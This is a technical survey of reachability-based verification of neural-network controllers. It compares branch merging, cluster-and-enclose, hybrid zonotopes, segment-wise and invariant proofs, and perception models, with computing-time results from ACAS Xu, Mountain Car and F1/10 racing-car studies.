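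Merging the branches at step 2 gives [−0.12, 0.12). About 40% of this set, the part between −0.05 and 0.05, is unreachable at that step. Merging also creates a spurious branch. All measurements are negative in one real branch and positive in the other, but the merged set contains states near zero, from which either command is possible. Following both commands and merging again gives the same set, [−0.12, 0.12). This also proves a result for all time, with only one set per step, but the result is weaker. It shows that the state never goes beyond 0.12 in either direction, but not that the loop avoids x = 0 at step 2.

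A tool that doesn't cut sets at the decision boundary loses much more precision. Without these cuts, merging at step 2 gives [−0.15, 0.15], and the merged set grows by 0.1 in each direction at every later step.

### Which branches can merge

Two branches can merge only if the same rules govern what happens next. The small loop meets this condition because its next state depends only on the current state and the noise. In the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance controller, the previous command determines which neural network runs next, so Clavière and colleagues merge only branches with the same command.

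The verifier caps the number of boxes it keeps at each control step. If there are too many, it finds the two boxes with the same command whose centres are closest, replaces them with the smallest box that contains both, and repeats until the number is within the cap. The cap must be at least five because there are five commands and boxes with different commands are never merged. With a cap of five, a run of 20 steps needs at most 100 box computations, although the commands allow up to 95 trillion sequences.

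Clavière and colleagues used this smallest possible cap in their test. They placed the other aircraft on a circle around the drone and divided its positions and headings into 198,764 pieces. If a piece failed verification, they halved it along three dimensions, up to twice. After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, they had proved 90.3% of the initial states safe. The share was only about 75% when the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right.

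They did not test a larger cap, so the effect of merging on the remaining 9.7% is unknown. Some of those states may really be unsafe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found the compressed system unsafe while assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

The verifier's distance measure may also cause poor merges. The published formula combines positions in feet and headings in radians without rescaling either. Two boxes at the same position with opposite headings are therefore only 3.14 units apart, closer than two boxes with the same heading that are four feet apart.

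### The cluster-and-enclose algorithm

Geng and colleagues developed a similar method for Taylor models in 2025 and added it to Verisig. The user chooses a cap B on the number of branches, and the verifier does the following at each step:

1. If there are no more than B branches, go straight to step 5.
2. Compute a box around each branch and take its midpoint.
3. Group the midpoints into B clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
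4. Replace the branches in each cluster with one Taylor model per state variable that encloses them all, and shrink-wrap it if its remainder is large.
5. Delete any branch whose box lies inside the box of a shrink-wrapped branch.

The enclosure is built around the average of the Taylor models in the cluster. If these are T₁, …, T_n, with average T̄ = (p̄, Ī), the merged model has the polynomial p̄ and the remainder

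Ī + [min(0, inf(T_i − T̄)), max(0, sup(T_i − T̄))],

where the minimum and maximum are over all i from 1 to n. The second interval covers the largest deviations below and above the average. The verifier bounds them with interval arithmetic because the exact values are hard to compute.

In the small loop at step 3, the branches are 0.015 + 0.035s and −0.015 + 0.035s, with s between −1 and 1. Their average is 0.035s, and each differs from it by 0.015. The merged model is therefore

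0.035s + [−0.015, 0.015],

which ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, as it should. At step 2 the average is also 0.035s, but the branches lie 0.085 on either side of it. The remainder is then ±0.085, or 71% of the width of the merged set.

Geng and colleagues give more than 10% of the total range as an example of a large remainder. By that standard, the verifier would shrink-wrap both merged sets. Shrink-wrapping a set produces a new polynomial that no longer shows which starting states lead to which parts of the set.

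The formula also increases errors the branches already have. Suppose two identical branches each have a remainder of ±r. Their average has the same remainder, but subtracting one Taylor model from the other adds their remainders, which gives ±2r. The formula then adds Ī, so the merged model has a remainder of ±3r, even though either branch alone would have been enough.

Deleting contained branches avoids this drawback, but the verifier must shrink-wrap the larger branch first. An ordinary Taylor model may fill only part of its box, so a smaller branch could lie inside the box and still contain states that the model does not cover.

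Midpoints are only a rough guide to how similar two boxes are. For example, a box 10 cm long and 1 cm wide can have the same midpoint as a box 1 cm long and 10 cm wide. When it does, the smallest box around both has an area of 100 cm², while the two together cover only 19 cm².

### Error bounds for each region

The study combined this algorithm with conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding perception error. This method uses the errors from past runs to calculate a bound that a new run will satisfy with a chosen probability, if the new run comes from the same distribution.

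For each region of the state space, Geng and colleagues recorded each run's largest perception error in that region. They set the region's bound high enough to cover all but a small share α_i of runs. The shares add up to 5%, so the chance that a run breaks any of the bounds is at most 5%.

With seven regions and equal shares, each region's bound may fail on only about 0.7% of runs. If 1,500 calibration runs all pass through a region, its bound is the 1,491st smallest recorded error. With two regions, it would be the 1,464th. Adding regions makes the statistical requirement stricter in each one, so it helps only if the errors differ between regions. Geng and colleagues placed the boundaries with a genetic algorithm that favoured tight bounds in frequently visited regions and early in the run, when errors have the most time to grow.

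They compared this approach with an existing method that sets a separate bound for each time step and therefore adds no branches.

### Mountain Car

For Mountain Car, Geng and colleagues used 4,000 simulated 90-step runs with blurred images, half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows the results with equal shares for all regions and those of the time-based method that had the narrowest sets. Total width is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all steps.

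| Error bounds | Total width | Widest set | Hours | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100.1 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 5 regions | 5.141 | 0.163 | 131.0 | 94.7% |
| 6 regions | 4.933 | 0.154 | 159.3 | 94.7% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

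Seven regions gave sets 21% narrower in total than the time-based bounds but took more than five times as long. Four regions gave sets only 4% narrower and still took more than twice as long. Even two regions took 116 hours, because their loose bounds led to very wide sets, which cross the boundary more often.

Allowing unequal shares made the sets slightly narrower in every case except seven regions. The shortfalls below 95% in the table are small enough to be due to chance in 2,000 test runs.

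The verifier had a cap of 300 branches per step, but Mountain Car never reached it, so the extra hours are the time that branching added without any merging.

### The racing car and the branch cap

Verifying the racing car required merging branches because its controller always steers fully left or fully right. The car starts in a 0.2 by 1 m area in the middle of a hallway and takes a corner during a 50-step, five-second run. A neural network and a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions of the car, estimate its distance and heading relative to a reference path.

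Geng and colleagues tested six caps, with nine regions and unequal shares. Verified clearance is the shortest distance between the computed sets and any wall.

| Cap on branches | Hours | Verified clearance (cm) | Total area of the sets (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.3 | 8.99 | 3.885 |
| 50 | 73.7 | 19.92 | 3.063 |
| 100 | 109.4 | 20.95 | 2.614 |
| 200 | 164.6 | 20.95 | 2.478 |
| 300 | 212.5 | 20.95 | 2.456 |
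| 500 | 335.8 | 20.95 | 2.446 |

Raising the cap from 25 to 50 more than doubled the clearance but took about 24 hours longer. Raising it from 100 to 500 tripled the time and reduced the total area by 6%, but did not improve the clearance.

The clearance stops improving because the car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the number of branches passes 50. A higher cap therefore prevents only merges that happen later, when the car is farther from the wall.

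Geng and colleagues put the start of this plateau at a cap of 50, although the table shows another centimetre of improvement between 50 and 100. The difference may have arisen because, with a cap of 50, later merges widened the sets enough to bring them within 19.92 cm of a wall after the car had passed its closest point. The published figures do not show where in the run each minimum occurred.

The best cap depends on the property to be proved. If the car must stay 5 cm from the walls, a cap of 25 is enough. For a 20 cm margin, the proof narrowly fails with a cap of 50 and succeeds with 100. No cap in the table is enough to prove the 30 cm margin that Ivanov and colleagues required in their 2019 study of a different controller.

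The study has no run without a cap, so it does not show how long verifying the racing car would take without merging. But even raising the cap from 300 to 500 added 123 hours.

Regional bounds helped less here than in Mountain Car. With a cap of 300, the best regional result had a total area of 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based one. All regional versions with at least five regions verified a clearance of more than 20 cm, while the time-based versions reached at most 19.99 cm. With four regions, the clearance was about 16 cm. Verification times were mostly similar for the two methods because the controller, not the region boundaries, caused nearly all the branching.

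Geng and colleagues suggest clustering branches by how much error a merge would add, instead of by their midpoints, and replacing the fixed cap with a limit on the added error per step. Either change would make merges more precise, but neither accounts for how close a set is to a wall, and an extra centimetre matters much more beside the corner than in the middle of the next hallway.

### Aggregation in hybrid-system tools

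Tools for hybrid automata merged sets long before neural controllers became common, mainly because the time of a mode switch is often uncertain. A verifier covers continuous motion with a chain of sets, one for each short time interval. If 20 consecutive sets touch a guard, the switch could happen in any of them, and each one starts a new chain in the next mode. After three such switches there can be 20³ = 8,000 chains, even if the automaton always visits the same modes in the same order.

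*Divide and Conquer*, a 2017 paper on hybrid-system reachability, distinguishes clustering, which reduces the number of sets, from aggregation, which leaves only one. In *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (2019), the merged set is the convex hull of the sets, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Flow*, the solver that the original Verisig used, can enclose the sets in a parallelotope, a box with slanted sides. In *Flow*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan let users choose some or all of the directions of the parallelotope's sides.

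SpaceEx, a tool for systems with linear dynamics, merges sets and checks whether a new set lies inside one it has already explored, in which case it doesn't need to explore the new set. Frehse, Donzé and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Efficient Set Representations in SpaceEx*, list these two steps as clustering and containment. *SpaceEx* (2011) reports completing such computations for systems with more than 100 variables. The toolbox described in *JuliaReach* (2019) can check containment before or after merging.

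In the small loop, the containment check would work even without merging, because each branch at step 3 lies inside the set from step 1. Cluster-and-enclose compares only branches at the same step, so it would not detect this repetition.

Merging remains common in newer tools. The algorithm in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) combines all sets that cross a guard into one convex set. It also stores computed reachable sets for reuse.

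### Undoing a merge that blocks the proof

Merging can introduce errors that lead to more merging. Duggirala and Bak (2019) describe an example in *Aggregation Strategies in Reachable Set Computation of Hybrid Systems*, using a gearbox model in which a sleeve may bounce off a gear several times before it engages. Merging added unreachable states, some of which allowed another bounce, and the extra bounce led to more merging. The computed sets eventually suggested that the sleeve could bounce forever.

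Duggirala and Bak merge sets first and undo only the merges that cause problems. If a merged set reaches an unsafe state, the verifier goes back to an earlier merge, splits the group of sets in half and recomputes from there. It does not merge the separated sets again. For the gearbox, which had no unsafe states, they split a merged set whenever it could reach more than one guard. The analysis then finished in 10 to 18 seconds, while SpaceEx and a version that never undid a merge both exceeded the one-minute limit.

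Merging into a more precise shape did not always save time. Merging into boxes took 10.2 seconds and needed 38 splits. Shapes fitted to the system's dynamics needed 35 splits but took 11.2 seconds. Merging into exact convex hulls exceeded the time limit because the hulls' descriptions grew with every merge.

Duggirala and Bak also studied a spacecraft approaching a satellite. Its engines may fail at any time between 70 − r and 70 + r, and it must then drift past without a collision. They increased r to see how much uncertainty each method could handle within one minute:

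| Method | Largest r verified |
|---|---|
| SpaceEx, convex hulls | about 30 |
| SpaceEx, partial merging guided by error | about 55 |
| Merging with later splits | 70, the full range |

The comparison is not entirely even because SpaceEx covers all moments in time, while Duggirala and Bak's tool checks the state only at fixed intervals and could miss a brief collision between checks. They chose intervals short enough to make this unlikely.

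This approach would suit the racing car. The verifier could start with a low cap and undo merges only where the computed set comes too close to a wall. Geng and colleagues did not test this, and it would help only if most merges were harmless. Their results suggest that many are, since the merges needed to stay within a cap of 100 did not change the clearance.

### Keeping the union exact

Some set representations can store several branches together without filling the gaps between them. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, which gives a convex shape with no gaps. A hybrid zonotope adds variables that can only be −1 or 1. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) defines it as the set of all points

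x = G_c z_c + G_b z_b + c

that satisfy

A_c z_c + A_b z_b = b,

where every entry of z_c lies between −1 and 1, and every entry of z_b is either −1 or 1. The vector c is the centre, the matrices G_c and G_b determine the shape, and the second equation can exclude some combinations of values.

Apart from one endpoint, the two branches of the small loop at step 2 are

x = 0.035z_c + 0.085z_b.

Setting z_b to −1 gives [−0.12, −0.05], and setting it to 1 gives [0.05, 0.12]. Neither interval includes the values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the verifier can still prove that the loop avoids x = 0 at that step.

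*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) states that hybrid zonotopes can represent any finite union of constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes restricted by linear equations. According to *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023), a hybrid zonotope with n binary variables represents up to 2^n constrained zonotopes. The small loop's 33.5 million branches after 50 steps therefore need only 25 binary variables.

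The description is compact, but checking it can still take a lot of computation. To prove safety, a solver has to show that no combination of binary values leads to an unsafe state. It can often rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the number it has to check doubles with each new variable.

Neural networks add many more binary variables. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses one binary variable, four continuous variables and three constraints for each ReLU neuron. A controller with two layers of 16 neurons therefore needs 32 binary variables. If the verifier adds a new copy of the network at every control step and simplifies nothing, it has 1,600 binary variables after 50 steps. Most of these describe the kinks in the ReLU functions, which need not cause branching in a Taylor-model analysis.

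An exact union also keeps duplicates. After 50 steps, the small loop's 25 binary variables describe the same two intervals millions of times, although one binary variable would be enough. The verifier still has to detect that the branches overlap before it can simplify the description.

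## Proofs and perception models that avoid branches

A verifier does not need to detect overlapping branches if the proof fixes in advance one small region where every branch must end. The next part of the proof can then start from that region as a single set. Ivanov and colleagues built their 2021 racing-car proof this way, with a separate part for each kind of track segment.

### Conditions for a segment-by-segment proof

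Each kind of segment has a pre-region, which contains the states in which the car may enter it, and a post-region, which contains the states in which the car may leave it. The proof needs four conditions:

1. Every initial state lies in a pre-region.
2. Every state in a post-region is at the end of its segment, so the car moves straight on to the next one.
3. From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches that segment's post-region without a collision and does not leave the segment anywhere else.
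4. Every car that leaves through a post-region enters the next segment inside its pre-region.

Only the third condition needs a reachability tool. The algorithm that chooses the regions enforces the first two. To check the fourth, the verifier converts the corners of each post-region to the next segment's coordinates and tests whether they lie in that segment's pre-region.

Safety follows by induction. The car starts in a pre-region, crosses the segment safely to the post-region and enters another pre-region, where the same argument applies. The fourth condition covers all 25 ordered pairs of the five kinds of segment, so the proof holds for any sequence of segments, including unseen tracks. It also shows that the car keeps completing segments instead of staying safe by stopping.

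All five kinds of segment share one small pre-region, a strip 8 cm wide and 24 cm long near the middle of the hallway, with headings that differ by at most 0.36 degrees. The speed is exactly 2.4 m/s, the car's top speed, so the proof does not cover a car that is still accelerating. The post-region of the 90-degree right turn is the same box, rotated and moved to the exit.

Within a segment, the verifier still has to follow every branch. At the end of the segment, it only checks that each branch lies in the post-region and can then discard them all. A 90-degree right turn averaged about eight branches per instance, so a single proof covering ten such turns without segments could produce about 1.4 billion branches if every branch kept splitting at that rate. With a segment-by-segment proof, the verifier checks the turn once and reuses the result.

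The post-region is in effect a merge that is fixed in the proof before the computation starts. Like any merge, it adds states that no branch reaches. The region must be large enough to contain the end of every branch, but if it is too large, the next segment may be impossible to verify from every state in it.

### Straights of any length

A straight can be arbitrarily long, so a finite computation cannot always follow the car to the end of it. One solution would be to find a set of states that the car never leaves, but this is hard even for a good controller. Suppose the set includes positions up to 0.85 m from the left wall, and the car is at that edge, pointing 0.005 radians to the right. The car leaves the set as soon as it moves, although the controller later steers it back.

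Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a recurrent set, one to which the car keeps returning. Let P contain the positions across the hallway, headings and speeds that the post-region allows, and let R be a smaller set inside P. The verifier proves two things:

- From the pre-region, the car reaches R safely before the end of the shortest permitted straight.
- From any state in R, the car returns to R further along the hallway and never leaves P on the way.

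The second result applies again each time the car returns to R. Wherever the straight ends, the car is in P and therefore in the post-region. The LiDAR scan in a straight does not depend on the car's distance along it, so the verifier needs to check the second result from only one starting distance. This check used a single instance with one branch and took about two and a half minutes.

### Finding the regions and covering wrong predictions

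The main difficulty is finding regions that fit together. Ivanov and colleagues use an algorithm that simulates the car from random states in the candidate regions. If a run crashes, its starting state must stay outside the pre-region. If a run goes from one region to the end of the segment, the state it reaches must belong to the next region. The algorithm enlarges the boxes that define the regions just enough to include all such states, and stops if a box would then contain a state that leads to a crash. Verisig still has to prove that the resulting regions work.

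The controller also has to suit the proof. The researchers rewarded it during training for returning to the middle of the hallway after most turns, because otherwise the post-regions might not fit inside the pre-regions. They repeated training and region-finding three or four times with different rewards before verification succeeded. Someone verifying a finished controller could not change its training rewards in this way.

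Wrong mode predictions can still cause branches within a segment, even when the proof is cut into segments. The third condition applies to the complete controller, including its mode predictor, so the car must reach the correct post-region even after a wrong prediction.

The predictor also stores its last output, which may still be wrong when the car enters a new segment. The pre-region describes only the car's position, heading and speed, so a sound proof must start from every mode that the predictor could have stored at that point.

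### Inductive invariants

If each part of the proof covers just one control step, the pre-region and post-region can be the same set, called an inductive invariant. A set I is an inductive invariant that proves safety if:

- I contains every initial state.
- Every possible successor of a state in I is also in I.
- I contains no unsafe state.

In the small loop with the noisy sign measurement, the interval [−0.12, 0.15] meets the first two conditions. The command −1 is possible for x ≥ −0.02 and leads to [−0.12, 0.05]. The command +1 is possible for x < 0.02 and leads to [−0.02, 0.12). Both results lie inside the original interval, so checking these two cases proves that the loop never leaves it. But like the merged set [−0.12, 0.12), this interval cannot be used to prove that the loop avoids x = 0 at step 2.

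Checking the second condition is hard when the controller is a large neural network. General-purpose logic solvers do not handle the network well, and specialised network verifiers cannot handle the equations of motion. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the work between the two. A network verifier bounds the commands that the controller can issue from the candidate set, and a logic solver checks whether those commands keep the system inside that set. If the bounds are too loose, the method halves the set in every dimension and repeats the check on each piece.

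The method has to record which commands go with which states. Suppose a controller makes a counter run from 0 to 3 and then reset, using the command −1 to count up and 1 to reset. If the verifier records only that both commands are possible, it must allow for the counter going from 3 to 4, and the proof fails. The proof succeeds once the verifier records that the command is always 1 when the counter is at 3.

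Zhou and Tripakis tested their method on an object moving through a two-dimensional maze. The candidate invariant was a rectangle inside the safe region. The table compares their method with giving the whole condition to a logic solver at once, for two-layer controllers and noise-free motion.

| Neurons per layer | Whole condition at once (seconds) | Divided method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.6 | 0.73 |
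| 48 | 410 | 0.52 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 |
| 64 | over 3,600 | 0.76 |
| 256 | over 3,600 | 1.68 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.94 |

They also tested versions in which each movement could be 50 to 100% of the commanded distance. Across both sets of tests, the method proved 17 of 18 candidates inductive and showed that the other was not. The slowest case took 5.23 seconds and 102 rounds of halving. Because the proof covers only one step, the pieces created by halving do not multiply over time as branches do.

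The main advantage over reachability analysis was that an invariant covers all future time. NNV, a reachability tool, took only a few seconds to analyse the noise-free maze with the largest controller, but its result covers only 50 steps.

The test problem was also much easier than the racing car. It had two state variables, and the controller received their exact values. The researchers supplied the candidate invariant, and their method only checks it. The invariant does not show that the object ever reaches its goal, whereas the segment-by-segment proof also establishes progress.

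More recent work uses theorem provers, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that reachability tools rarely handle more than a few hundred time steps. It combines a solver's proof about the network with a proof about the physical system in the Rocq theorem prover, and establishes safety for all future time.

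*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes a related method called VerSAILLE. The method takes a set of control actions that a theorem prover has shown to be safe indefinitely and turns it into a specification for the network. Any network that meets the specification has the same safety guarantee, so verification doesn't require following the closed loop step by step.

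### Replacing branches with cells

Changing the perception model can also reduce branching. In the racing-car studies, the verifier detects during the computation that a ray could hit more than one wall. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, remove this uncertainty beforehand by dividing the robot's surroundings into cells within which each LiDAR ray always hits the same wall.

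This makes the sensor model very simple. Suppose a wall lies on the line n·z = b, and a ray leaves position p in a fixed direction d, where d has length 1. The measured distance is

r = (b − n·p)/(n·d).

The denominator is constant, so the distance is a linear function of position plus a constant. The wall that a ray hits changes only where the ray passes through a corner of an obstacle. The cell boundaries therefore include lines through those corners, parallel to the rays.

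Sun and colleagues write that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of rays and corners, but give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the cells. For lines in a plane, the number of cells grows at most quadratically with the number of lines. With 21 rays and 10 corners, there are 210 lines, which create at most 22,156 cells. Dividing up other state variables, such as speed, multiplies this number.

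The verifier then builds a graph of the cells. It starts by assuming that the robot can move from any cell to any other, then removes each connection it can prove impossible. To save work, it first tests groups of cells. If the robot cannot reach any part of a group, the verifier removes all those connections at once. Finally, it marks the cells that contain obstacles as unsafe and works backwards to find every cell from which the robot might reach them. The remaining cells are safe for unlimited time.

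A cell with several possible successors plays the same role as a branching set. But the verifier stores each cell only once, so the number of paths leading to it no longer matters.

The proof assumes noise-free scans, linear equations of motion and known obstacles with straight edges. The LiDAR must also keep the same heading, as on a drone that moves without turning. If the heading changed, d would change, the distance formula would no longer be linear and the cell boundaries would rotate. The method therefore does not apply directly to the racing car, which has to turn.

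Cameras have no comparably simple formula. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to generate the runway images that a camera on an aircraft's wing would capture as the aircraft taxis. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two variables for other differences between images, such as whether a painted dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller reduces the input from 128 pixels to four numbers.

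Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the range of possible steering angles and then every cell the aircraft could reach in the next step. The two image variables could take any value in their range at every step, so the proof also covers images that change during a run.

The verifier proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for most starting positions. The exceptions were starts near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, from which it may actually leave the runway. When the aircraft started anywhere across the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable cells shrank to a small group near the centre line within 16 seconds. The group then stopped changing, which proves that the aircraft stays there.

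The method has no branches to track, but rounding to whole cells after every step adds unreachable states. Dividing each of the racing car's four variables into 128 intervals would also produce about 268 million cells.

The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how far each of their 10,000 training images was from the closest generated one. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. This suggests that the generator covers the training data well, but those images came from a single 200 m stretch of runway in a flight simulator.

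### Bounding images directly

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, use geometric transformations instead of learned image generators, because a generator's output may not include every image the controller could receive. In Acrobot, a system of two linked arms, the first arm's angle determines how to rotate its picture. The second arm's picture rotates and also shifts with the end of the first arm.

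For one object in front of a background, the brightness of a pixel is

Y = (1 − α)·Y₀ + α·Y₁,

where Y₀ is the background's brightness, Y₁ the object's, and α the share of the pixel that the object covers. If the arm's angle is uncertain, a pixel near its edge might show the arm, the background or a mixture. A verifier could treat these as separate cases, but Estornell and colleagues bound the brightness from above and below with linear functions of the angle. They combine the bounds for all the objects and pass them through the controller and the equations of motion.

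The perception model therefore creates no branches, and uncertainty about what a pixel shows only widens the bounds. For a reflected LiDAR ray, the bounds would include distances that the sensor never reports, which is the drawback Waite and colleagues warned about.

The method produced valid reachable sets for several steps of three standard control problems, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The sets grew looser with each step, especially for Acrobot's second arm. The researchers suggest splitting the sets to tighten the bounds, which would bring back some of the work that the method saves.

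These results show where the system can go over a short period, but not that it is safe for a complete run. They also require a known model of the motion and a scene that separates neatly into objects. Simulated pictures meet these conditions much more easily than camera images of a street.

### Replacing branches with probabilities

Sometimes following every branch makes a safety proof impossible. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle 50 m away at 20 m/s and brakes only when its camera detects the obstacle. If the detector can miss the obstacle at any distance, then in one branch it misses every time, so the car never brakes and comes within 5 m of the obstacle after 2.25 seconds. The proof fails even if such a run is extremely unlikely.

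In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the probability of a safe run. Their model divides the car's possible states into a finite number of cells. From each cell, the car moves on after either a detection or a miss, each with a range of possible probabilities. Sequences of detections and misses that lead to the same cell share one model state, so the model does not grow with the number of sequences.

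The ranges come from test data. Cleaveland and colleagues group the data into bins by distance from the obstacle and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. With 20 bins, they would need 99.75% confidence in each interval to be 95% confident in all of them at once.

This confidence interval describes only the average rate in a bin, and the rate may differ between the bin's near and far ends. The researchers estimate the difference by fitting a smooth curve to all the data, and widen the interval by that amount on each side. In their artificial test case, the detection rate is 62% at 30 m and 50% at 35 m. If the confidence interval for the 30 to 35 m bin were 54 to 58%, they would widen it to about 42 to 70%. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer data points, which makes the confidence intervals wider.

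They tested the method in a driving simulator with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the true chance of a safe run was probably between 30 and 38%. The full method's range contained this interval for every bin width they tried. An earlier method, which uses the observed detection rates without a margin, never produced a range that contained it.

The result is therefore a reliable estimate of risk, not a proof that the car is safe. It depends on the fitted curve changing at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. The model also treats detections as independent of each other once the car's state is known. If fog or an unusual vehicle caused the detector to miss many times in a row, the true crash risk could be higher than the model predicts.

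## How branching compares with other limits on verification

Restructuring a proof to avoid branches is worth the effort only if branching accounts for much of the computation. The 2023 results of Waite and colleagues provide a test of this, because verification branches often for their racing car and hardly ever for their Mountain Car.

### Total computing time

The study does not report the total computing time, but it equals the average time per instance multiplied by the number of instances. The last column estimates how much of this time would be saved if no instance branched, assuming that every branch takes equally long. This estimate is an upper limit because branches share the steps before they split.

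| System | Branches per instance | Total instance-hours (derived) | Largest saving without branching (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, contrast | 1.26 | 11,000 | 21% |
| Mountain Car, composite | 1.38 | 21,700 | 28% |
| Mountain Car, blur | 1.02 | 35,700 | 2% |
| F1/10 car | 6.88 | 24,600 | 85% |

Mountain Car with blur had almost no branches, yet it took 45% more computing time than the racing car, partly because the blur instances ran on a slower computing cluster. If they had run as fast as the contrast instances, whose networks are the same size, they would have taken about 27,700 hours, still more than the racing car. But the slower machines probably also caused more timeouts, and each timeout added four instances. If blur had needed only as many instances as contrast, its total would have been close to 11,000 hours.

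Mountain Car with both kinds of noise is a fairer comparison because it ran on the same servers as the racing car. Its total in hours was only 12% lower than the racing car's, even though it had a fifth as many branches per instance. Adding the 24-hour runs that the restart rule probably discarded makes the two totals almost equal, at about 25,700 and 26,000 hours.

The two systems reach these totals differently. The racing car had about 56,700 branches over all its instances, 32 times as many as Mountain Car's 1,800. But a Mountain Car branch took more than 12 hours on average, compared with 26 minutes for the racing car. One reason is that Mountain Car has a horizon of 200 steps, while the racing car's is 70. Each Mountain Car step also involves a 600-pixel picture and five networks, while the racing car's scan has 21 readings.

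Branching can also add computation indirectly. Some of the racing car's 8,236 instances may exist only because larger pieces would have branched too much, but the published averages cannot separate this effect from ordinary approximation error.

### Time inside and outside the networks

Large perception networks are another possible bottleneck. For each study, the table shows the share of verification time spent on networks and the number of weights in the networks that may run at each control step. The weight counts are calculated from the published layer sizes and leave out the constant added at each neuron.

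| System | Weights (derived) | Share of time in networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 car, 64 neurons per layer | 5,500 | 8–12% |
| 2019 car, 128 neurons per layer | 19,200 | 5–6% |
| 2021 car | 5,300 | about 5% |
| 2023 car | 54,200 | 42% |
| 2023 Mountain Car | 138,000–198,000 | 48–54% |

For the cars, the rest of the time goes to the equations of motion, the length of each laser ray and the guards that determine which wall a ray hits. Ivanov and colleagues verified a version without LiDAR in 2021. On the 90-degree right turn, removing the sensor cut the time outside the networks from 5.5 hours per instance to 218 seconds, a factor of about 90. The number of branches fell by a factor of only 5.5, so each branch must also have taken about a sixteenth of the time on average.

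LiDAR therefore creates more branches and adds work to each one. Some of the difference comes from the mode predictor, which the version without LiDAR also lacked.

The 2023 car kept the 2021 car's 21 rays and almost the same equations of motion, but its networks had ten times as many weights, most of them in the classifier that flags corrupted rays. The work inside the networks grew while the work on the ray geometry stayed about the same, so the networks accounted for a larger share of the total work.

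How much a faster network verifier would help therefore depends on the proof. If analysing the networks took no time, the 2021 proofs would take only 5% less time, the 2023 racing-car proof 42% less, and Mountain Car with contrast noise 54% less. Larger networks also make branching slower, since the verifier has to analyse them again in every branch.

About half of the verification time for Mountain Car still went to steps outside the networks, although its equations of motion fit on two lines. The study does not explain what those steps were.

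### The 2019 scaling experiment

In their 2019 case study, Ivanov and colleagues varied the network size, the number of rays and the training algorithm to find out what Verisig could handle. They first split the initial set into pieces 0.5 cm wide, then tried 0.2 and 0.1 cm if the proof failed. They gave up on a controller if Verisig had not finished the 0.1 cm pieces after ten hours.

The researchers used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good each action is. TD3 uses two critics, which makes training more stable. The reward was 10 points for each safe step minus 0.05 times the square of the steering angle in degrees, with a penalty of 100 points for a crash. On a straight, steering fully to one side carried a penalty of 11.25 points, more than the step earned. The researchers hoped the steering penalty would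 produce smoother controllers that are easier to verify. They dropped it in turns, where it hindered training.

The table shows the controllers that Verisig could handle. Total hours are the average time multiplied by the number of pieces.

| Controllers | Width of a piece | Paths per piece | Total hours each (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, 21 rays | 0.2 cm | 1.15–1.32 | 115 |
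| Three TD3, 64 neurons per layer, 21 rays | 0.5 cm | 2.2–2.83 | 53–96 |
| Two TD3, 128 neurons per layer, 21 rays | 0.5 cm | 1.6–1.78 | 42–66 |
| One TD3, 64 neurons per layer, 41 rays | 0.2 cm | 2.19 | about 325 |

The training algorithm affected verification more than the size of the network did. The DDPG controllers that finished had the fewest paths, yet they took more computing time than any 21-ray TD3 controller. Their steering was so sensitive to small changes in the scan that Verisig needed 100 pieces instead of 40. Verification did not finish for the other four DDPG controllers, including all three with 128 neurons per layer. Of the six TD3 controllers with 21 rays, verification succeeded for five and the tool crashed on one.

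More rays also made verification harder. The smaller 41-ray controller took at least three times as long to verify as any 21-ray TD3 controller, and two of its 100 pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours. Verification failed completely for the larger 41-ray controller and both 61-ray controllers. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that Verisig could handle about 40 rays, a small fraction of the 1,081 in a full scan.

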